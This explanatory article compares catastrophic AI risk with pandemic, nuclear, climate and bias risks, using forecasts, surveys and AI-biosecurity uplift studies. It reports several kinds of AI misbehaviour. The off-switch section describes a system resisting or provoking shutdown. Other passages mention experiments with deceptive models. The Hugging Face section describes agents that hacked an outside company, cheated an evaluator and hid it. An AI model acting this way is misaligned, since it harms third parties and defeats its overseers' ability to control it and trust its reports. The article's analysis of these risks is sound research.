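# Catastrophic AI risk and other global risks: how the research agendas relate

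## Which risks are being compared, and who studies them?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will be a main cause of a worldwide disaster. Its research field is newer than those for other global risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Other researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring and lending. These groups compete for attention and money, or believe they do, and they argue about which danger deserves effort first. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "catastrophic", "existential" and "speculative" in several senses, often within one debate.

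### The risks

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a worldwide scale. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, illustrated the scale with rough numbers. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region of the world escapes it, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage would not. The institute saw no need to draw an exact line between these examples, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Other authors use different thresholds. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population.

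Existential risks are a narrower category. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare, and he called those that were worst on both measures existential. An existential disaster would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The impact of an asteroid several kilometres across is a clear example. Permanence distinguishes these risks more than suffering does. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade and moderate global warming as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from them, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. For the same reason, he counted an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk, but not a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan.

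The second half of that definition is contentious, because judging what would curtail humanity's potential requires a view of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach measures existential risk by the loss of vast quantities of future value. They argue that this measure rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits; longtermists give great weight to the people of the far future.) Bostrom's own text partly supports them, since he counted as an existential disaster a world in which human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity". Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest treating extinction risk and existential risk separately. Much of the comparison between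 AI and other dangers does not depend on this dispute, because extinction and the collapse of civilisation are bad on nearly any view of the good.

Catastrophic AI risk is a global catastrophic risk in which AI is a main cause. Grey and Segerie sort these risks by where the responsibility lies. In misuse, a person deliberately causes harm with AI's help, for example by using a capable model to make a biological weapon they could never have made alone. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In systemic risks, no single party is responsible, and the harm arises as AI spreads through economies and institutions, such as when power becomes concentrated in the few firms that own the systems. Real cases will often involve more than one of these causes.

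Misalignment matters most when it leads to loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined this in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members.

Algorithmic bias means systematic and unjustified differences in how an automated system treats groups of people. For example, a bank's scoring program might reject mortgage applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same repayment record. Grey and Segerie class bias in hiring and lending as an individual and local risk, along with privacy violations and self-driving car crashes. They point to the AI Incident Database, a public register of more than 1,000 cases of all kinds in which AI did harm or nearly did. Bias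 differs from the other risks in this comparison because it falls well below the threshold for a global catastrophe and is already happening.

### The research communities

The AI safety community is concerned mainly with preventing severe harm from capable AI systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes its central question as what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to keep such a system's goals in line with human values. The early methods came from philosophy and decision theory. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) gives the example of the off switch. A system that chooses whatever action scores highest needs a score for being switched off. If the score is too low, the system will resist shutdown. If it is too high, the system will provoke its overseers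 into pressing the button. If the designers balance the scores so that the system is indifferent, it has reason to gamble, and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. This kind of argument requires no experiments, but its force depends on whether real systems resemble the idealised one, and Burden and colleagues note that humans do not obviously maximise anything. Since the rise of deep learning after 2012, researchers have had working systems to test, and the usual evidence now includes experiments in which models deceive people or exploit flaws in the objectives their developers set.

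AI ethics is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI. The mathematician Häggström, who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, lists among its subjects bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the carbon footprint of training large models. Its practitioners audit deployed systems, study cases, analyse law and interview people affected by automated decisions, so their evidence is mostly about things that have already happened. Häggström regards the difference between AI ethics and AI safety as largely one of emphasis, though the two fields are on poor terms. He also wants people to stop calling AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term", because many experts expect the decisive advances within years, possibly this decade.

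Biosecurity researchers study how to prevent and contain disease outbreaks, whether from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. They run disease surveillance, model how infections spread, write laboratory safety rules and review "dual-use" research, which could serve medicine or weapons. Most of their evidence comes from past epidemics, and some comes from experiments on pathogens. Climate scientists study how greenhouse gases change the climate and how those changes affect people and ecosystems. They use thermometer and satellite records, traces of past climates in ice and sediment, and physical models that they can check against both. Of all these research communities, they have the longest record of measurements of the risk they study.

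The last group studies global catastrophic risks in general, a field often called existential risk studies. *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) dates the field to the past two decades and divides its history into three waves. Transhumanist hopes for technology shaped the first wave. Longtermism and effective altruism, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, shaped the second. The third grew out of contact with neighbouring fields such as disaster studies. Its researchers borrow much of their evidence from specialists and add their own models of how societies collapse.

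One reason to study such different dangers together is that they can cause harm in similar ways. The Future of Humanity Institute observed that asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and alter the climate, and that much of the damage from many disasters comes afterwards, through the breakdown of social order. It also argued that the risks have to be compared because attention is scarce and prevention is expensive.

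### How AI joined the list

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the result could be human extinction. Serious researchers of global risk avoided such ideas for a long time. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was justified, given how little theory or observation there was at the time.

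Bostrom's 2002 paper included AI in a ranking of the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, from most to least probable. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and it deserves no more weight than that. Deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology came first, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody might switch off came third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, one place above a genetically engineered pathogen. Natural disease came ninth, and runaway global warming came eleventh and last.

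In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković published a reference book on the subject, which brought together 25 experts on natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. Rees wrote the foreword. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded an institute for AI safety in 2000, contributed *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI risk to a wide public in 2014, when deep learning was starting to produce systems that made the risk seem less remote.

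The best-known comparison came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the purpose given in the preamble was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

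The sentence mentions neither climate change nor algorithmic bias, but there is little reason to see hostility in this. The words "such as" leave the list open, climate scientists were among the signatories, and the press release called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel from AI. TechSpot reported that the center's own list of AI risks included the perpetuation of bias. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used the two chosen examples to point out that the public had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war. Still, a short list of priorities is a ranking even if its drafters don't intend one, and people read it that way. Almost immediately, TechTarget reported the objection that society should deal with existing bias first.

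### What "speculative" means

Critics of AI safety often call its subject speculative, or dismiss it more harshly. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent voice in AI ethics whom Häggström quotes, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". "Speculative" can mean that a claim is based only on imagination, or just that the event in question has not happened. Burden and colleagues use the word in the first sense for most twentieth-century writing on the subject, which had neither a formal framework nor observations to support it. Bostrom readily applied it to his own field in the second sense. A workable definition is that a claim is speculative to the extent that it depends on steps nobody has yet observed.

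Research on these risks uses two kinds of evidence. Recorded harm is damage that somebody has documented. Anticipatory evidence comes from mechanisms, tests and trends, and it concerns an event that has not yet fully happened. The evidence on bias in lending is mostly recorded harm, while the evidence on an AI takeover is mostly anticipatory. This difference alone does not mean that AI safety relies on guesses while the established fields rely on facts.

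The established fields study risks that are partly observed and partly conjectural. No engineered pandemic has occurred. Rees, in the preface to the volume he edited with Beard and colleagues, calls such pandemics "conjectural threats" and says that their probability is rising. The reasons for concern are indirect. Natural epidemics show how fast a disease can cross the world, and laboratory accidents show what altered viruses can do. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice and instead made a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Extending that result to people is an inference. Scientists have recorded climate change to date and its damage, but they rely on physics, models and evidence from the distant past to study a world several degrees hotter than today's.

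There can be no record of human extinction to learn from, so Bostrom concluded that trial and error, the usual way of learning to manage a danger, is useless here. He added that humanity's long survival is weak evidence of how likely extinction was, because people can only find themselves on a planet where it has not yet happened.

The evidence for these risks still differs in strength. Forecasts of extreme warming use well-tested physics to extend a measured trend, and forecasts of an engineered pandemic start from thousands of real epidemics. The argument for loss of control over AI has weaker support. It depends on a capable system pursuing goals that its developers did not give it, against their restrictions and outside a test. Until the middle of 2026, the evidence for such behavior came mainly from controlled experiments.

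### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The UN panel's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that no human directed the individual steps and that the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

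The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes the event as actual harm rather than a hazard, although it says no customer data was stolen. The panel had already warned in July, in its first general report, that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would obey instructions, according to Rudaw. The incident gave the panel a case with an outside victim. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in its press release that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of a system if it had the wrong goal, was able to pursue it and worked in surroundings that did not prevent it. He said all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

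How much the case proves depends on what went wrong. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the system did what its makers built it to do, because agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. The paper treats the breach as a failure of secure design and oversight, proposes legal liability as the remedy, and says that talk of agents that "cheat" shifts blame from the company to its product. Much of this argument is sound, and the panel accepts some of it: its "default interpretation" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a company can be negligent and its system misaligned at the same time. Better security would have contained the agents, but the lack of it doesn't explain why they acted as they did. The panel's graver worry is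 that current training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

People stopped these agents, so the breach is not an example of a system that nobody could halt. The panel's brief does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and the panel says it is not predicting that outcome. It also says that uncertainty about the danger is not evidence that people will keep control of more capable systems.

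## Can the size of these risks be compared?

The UN panel gave no probability for severe loss of control over AI. Others have estimated that risk, and the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, partly to help governments and donors decide where to direct effort. The estimates are based on very different kinds of evidence, and small changes in the question change how the risks rank.

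### Where the estimates come from

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a disaster from the frequency of similar past disasters, a causal model of how it would happen, or expert judgement. Past frequencies work best for natural hazards, because geologists can count craters and eruptions, and historians have centuries of records on plagues. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* puts the historical rate of great natural plagues at about 25% per century, or roughly 20% for the years to 2100. A sensible forecaster would lower that figure because medicine has improved.

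Climate scientists rely mainly on causal models, which are well tested for predicting how emissions affect temperature but less reliable for predicting how temperature affects famine, war and deaths.

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since the two bombs dropped in 1945, so the yearly probability of a nuclear war is probably no more than a few percent, but this record does not narrow the estimate much further. Researchers can use models of fire and soot to help estimate the consequences, but the chance that a war starts is mostly a matter of judgement. Epidemiologists can model how an engineered pathogen would spread, but nobody knows how often attacks would release one, so that estimate also rests mostly on judgement. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on judgement most of all, because there are no past cases and no tested model. Algorithmic bias needs no such forecast, because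 auditors can measure it directly.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total for all the risks he considered was 1 in 6. These were one person's informed judgements, and he meant them as rough orders of magnitude.

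In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried a more structured method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear, biological or climate risk. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams over four stages, with prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

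Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers also asked each participant to predict the other participants' answers, and rewarded those who came closest. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000.

| Risk | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: catastrophe by 2100 |
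|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | no forecast | no forecast |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The columns are not directly comparable. Ord's category includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, and his period is twenty years longer. The organisers also asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey after the main tournament, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

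Even so, the table shows that the comparison depends heavily on the threshold. The superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Both answers can be right, because a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave people alive in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas an AI system might deliberately hunt down the survivors, as Astral Codex Ten suggests. Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which risk comes second. Ord rated engineered pandemics about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated nuclear war as more dangerous than engineered pandemics.

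*Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*, a report on another project, partly fills the gap on climate. The firm Good Judgment assembled a group to answer 22 climate questions, and the group put a 1% probability on climate change being a necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, cause of human extinction by 2100. This would include extinction through a war that would not have happened without a drought. The tournament's superforecasters gave the same probability to extinction from all causes, so the climate estimate is hard to believe unless climate change plays a part in all of them. Most of the group saw no way for climate change to lead to human extinction, but they thought billions of deaths were possible.

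### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI, the specialists' medians were 12% and 3%. The institute says the two groups disagreed most about AI, but it measured the gap in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap on extinction is about eightfold for AI and about sevenfold for nuclear war, using the 0.55% for nuclear specialists that a reader quotes below the announcement. Specialists were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters about the specialists' own subjects.

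Participants were paid to argue for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they wouldn't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Recruitment may also explain some of the gap between specialists and superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and one superforecaster met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

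*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scored forecasts on the 38 shorter-term questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. Superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

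Across all the questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that the specialists were also right about extinction. The tournament's AI forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the misses show that the participants expected slower progress than occurred.

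### The newest forecasts

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its May and June 2026 survey, which again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the chances are 5% and 10%. The experts attribute about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow case and two-thirds in the rapid one.

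Without either assumption, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% and 10%. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. In September, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, though one model's forecast was 1.5%. AI models have recently matched superforecasters on questions that are answered soon enough to score, which is some reason to trust their forecasts, but people had the same reason to trust the superforecasters in 2022.

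None of this updates Ord's list. The 2026 survey compares AI with the total risk but does not rank it against engineered pandemics, nuclear war or climate change individually. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face breach became public.

Other surveys look more alarming because they ask different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no end date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median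 as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models, but it would be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts, because they learned from human writing, including writing about this debate.

### From probabilities to priorities

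People cannot decide what to work on from probability alone, so the usual next step is to calculate an expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If an event could have several outcomes, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by its damage and adds the results.

Expected loss measures how big a problem is, but a donor wants to know how much good the next million dollars would do. Effective altruists often break that question into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase that effort. Their product is the good done per extra dollar. A neglected problem scores well because donors have probably not yet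 funded its best projects, as they have in a crowded field.

The following numbers are invented. Risk A is a familiar danger with good historical data. Risk B has never happened, and forecasters disagree about its probability by a factor of ten. There is one programme to address each risk, and the two programmes cost the same.

| Invented figures | Risk A | Risk B, low estimate | Risk B, high estimate |
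|---|---|---|---|
| Probability this century | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 5 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| Share of the risk the programme removes | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 50,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

On the low estimate, the money should go to Risk A, where it prevents two and a half times as many expected deaths. On the high estimate, which differs only in one probability, it should go to Risk B, where it prevents four times as many. The order reverses again if nobody really knows how to reduce Risk B. If the programme removes only 0.2% of that risk, for example, it prevents 40,000 expected deaths even on the high estimate, fewer than for Risk A.

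Estimates of AI risk often differ by more than a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

People who disagree about how likely each risk is can still agree on where extra resources should go. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both specialists and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters rated nuclear war the more likely catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters' final answer gave the largest share to nuclear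 war. They probably favoured AI for the extra resources because they thought existing work on it was small for the size of the risk. These answers date from 2022, and funding has changed since.

### Objections to expected loss

Some critics think the probabilities are meaningless. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI is worse than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and only need to know how often it happens, yet medicine still took more than a century to build the shared vocabularies and reporting systems needed to measure that. Forecasters have no agreed list of AI catastrophes to which they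 could assign probabilities.

Risk estimates can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One employee of the institute, speaking personally, guessed that the effect was smaller among specialists and superforecasters, but gave no measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when the question concerned the automation of labour instead of human-level machine intelligence. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" for AI doom and added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

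This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, especially a precise one, but a poor reason to ignore the risk. A government that spends nothing on an unquantified danger is in effect treating it as negligible, and that judgment needs justification too. Carpenter and colleagues still want the risks quantified. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurers already make such estimates for imagined attacks. One official scenario specifies a radioactive car bomb, the street corner in Atlanta and the wind speed.

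A different worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could dominate the comparison. Suppose that human extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. Then a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of 10 million lives, and by this arithmetic it outweighs a disaster certain to kill 1 million people now. Anyone who can describe a large enough loss could demand unlimited resources to prevent it, however weak the evidence. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

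Most of the argument about AI does not depend on such numbers. The experts' estimate of a 2% chance by 2050, applied to the deaths of a tenth of today's 8 billion people, gives 16 million expected deaths without counting future generations. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive justifies precautions, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The objection is stronger against particular projects. A research grant might lower the probability of extinction by one part in a billion or not at all, and nobody can forecast which. Donors who justify such a grant by the number of people who might live in the future are relying on the arithmetic to which the objection applies.

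Another view is that injustice should not be included in a total of expected harm at all. A count of expected deaths omits who is responsible and whether anybody wronged the victims. A bank that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity wrongs them even if none of them dies, and the greater harm of engineered pandemics does not justify continuing the practice. On this view, fairness limits what institutions may do to people, even when exceeding those limits would bring a larger benefit elsewhere.

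That seems right about the bank, but it applies less to a research funder, who must divide a fixed budget between audits of lenders and surveillance of viruses and wrongs nobody by how the money is split. Deaths are surely relevant to that decision. The funder could give injustice its own weight in the total, but that weight would be a moral choice that no survey of experts could settle. Fairness and survival also don't always conflict, since the harms of climate change, for example, are likely to fall hardest on poor people in low-income countries. Expected deaths can help to compare an AI catastrophe with a pandemic or a nuclear war, but they can't show whether any of these matters more than discrimination.

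### Is the probability of AI doom minuscule?

In November 2026, six academics in philosophy and computer science argued in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that the risks from AI and climate change are easy to compare. They wrote that any rational estimate of the probability of AI doom "should be minuscule", while the race to build advanced AI could hasten catastrophic climate change (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026).

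Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that a significant probability of doom requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and that there are no grounds for expecting it soon. They are responding to a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Bengio, predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that very rapid progress will follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress also depends on chip design, data and perhaps undiscovered ideas in cognitive science, any of which could be a bottleneck. They add that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, and they see no evidence that AI systems, though able to write code, could work out on their own how to build something more intelligent. They also say that the agents in the Hugging Face breach merely completed a task in an unintended way, as robot vacuum cleaners do, and that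 OpenAI is responsible.

The point about bottlenecks is fair, and it counts against confident predictions about 2028. But the article moves from "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly slim" within a few paragraphs, which does not follow. If nobody knows how to build AGI, nobody knows how far away it is, and the lack of a complete roadmap doesn't show that it is distant, because every invention lacks one until it is made.

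The argument also depends heavily on the word "soon". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened. Those experts could be wrong, but even a 10% chance of AGI by 2070 would imply a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2100, using the tournament superforecasters' estimate that AGI by 2070 would bring a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. That is the same as Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from climate change. To conclude that the risk is minuscule, Hattiangadi and colleagues would have to show that AGI is almost impossible this century or that it would be almost perfectly safe, and their case against imminent AGI does not establish either claim.

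New evidence on the article's central claim appeared the day after it was published. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Its main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

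So AI is already helping to build better AI, at a scale that an outside evaluator could detect. This is evidence for the first step in Chan's argument, so it is wrong to say that the argument as a whole has "no evidence". But it is far from proof that the process will run by itself. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much of research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Klainerman (2026) makes a related point in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, arguing that AI's recent successes in mathematics do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

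Faster research is also not in itself a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, though it found that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the experts' reasoning, faster research makes the rapid scenario more likely, and they rated an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times as probable in that scenario as in the slow one.

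The climate half of the article is stronger on recorded trends than in its claim that climate change is an existential risk. That claim depends on tipping points and social collapse that nobody has observed, and the article rejects this kind of step as "pure speculation" when the subject is AI. Supporters of AI safety can be just as inconsistent. In *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one contributor dismisses the idea that climate change is comparable to AI because no economic model predicts that warming will cause a collapse in living standards. The same contributor then offers a personal estimate of more than 20% that civilisation will be "completely upended" within 20 to 30 years, and so expects a published model for climate change but accepts personal judgement for AI. The case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on either comparison,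 because the damage from warming is already measurable and would be worth preventing whatever the probability of an AI catastrophe.

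## How are AI risk and pandemic risk connected?

Ord and the organisers of the 2022 tournament treated AI and engineered pandemics as separate risks, but the two overlap. If someone used an AI system to help make and release a deadly virus, the resulting pandemic would also be an AI catastrophe. No other established risk is linked to AI by so few steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of AI risk from cause to harm and classes biological misuse as a direct path, in which a person uses a model's dangerous ability to develop and release a pathogen that kills people.

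Two kinds of AI system could help such a person. General-purpose language models can explain the science, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed, which mostly reduces the skill a user needs. Biological design tools are trained on genetic and protein data and can propose new proteins or whole genomes. These tools have mainly been useful to specialists, but that is changing because AI agents can now operate them for the user. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that agents make the tools accessible to novices and let experts test far more designs.

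Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. In the nearest result, researchers used a design tool to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them were viable.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available tools, usually an internet search. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone, and 10 in 100 complete it with the internet and AI. The uplift is then twofold, or five percentage points. A chatbot that accurately repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who can find the textbook.

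Nobody can run the most direct test of whether AI helps people build weapons, which would ask volunteers to build one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that even studying AI assistance with weapons could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and have to judge how well the results apply to weapons.

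The cheapest way to measure a model's virology skill is a question test. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025, outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. But a question test measures the model alone, and a novice using the model may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

Planning trials test whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Two early trials, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant benefit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a later trial, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy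 Deloitte graded the plans. Bengio and colleagues call the assistance in this trial substantial, though they warn that such studies have been small and go out of date quickly. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it reviewed.

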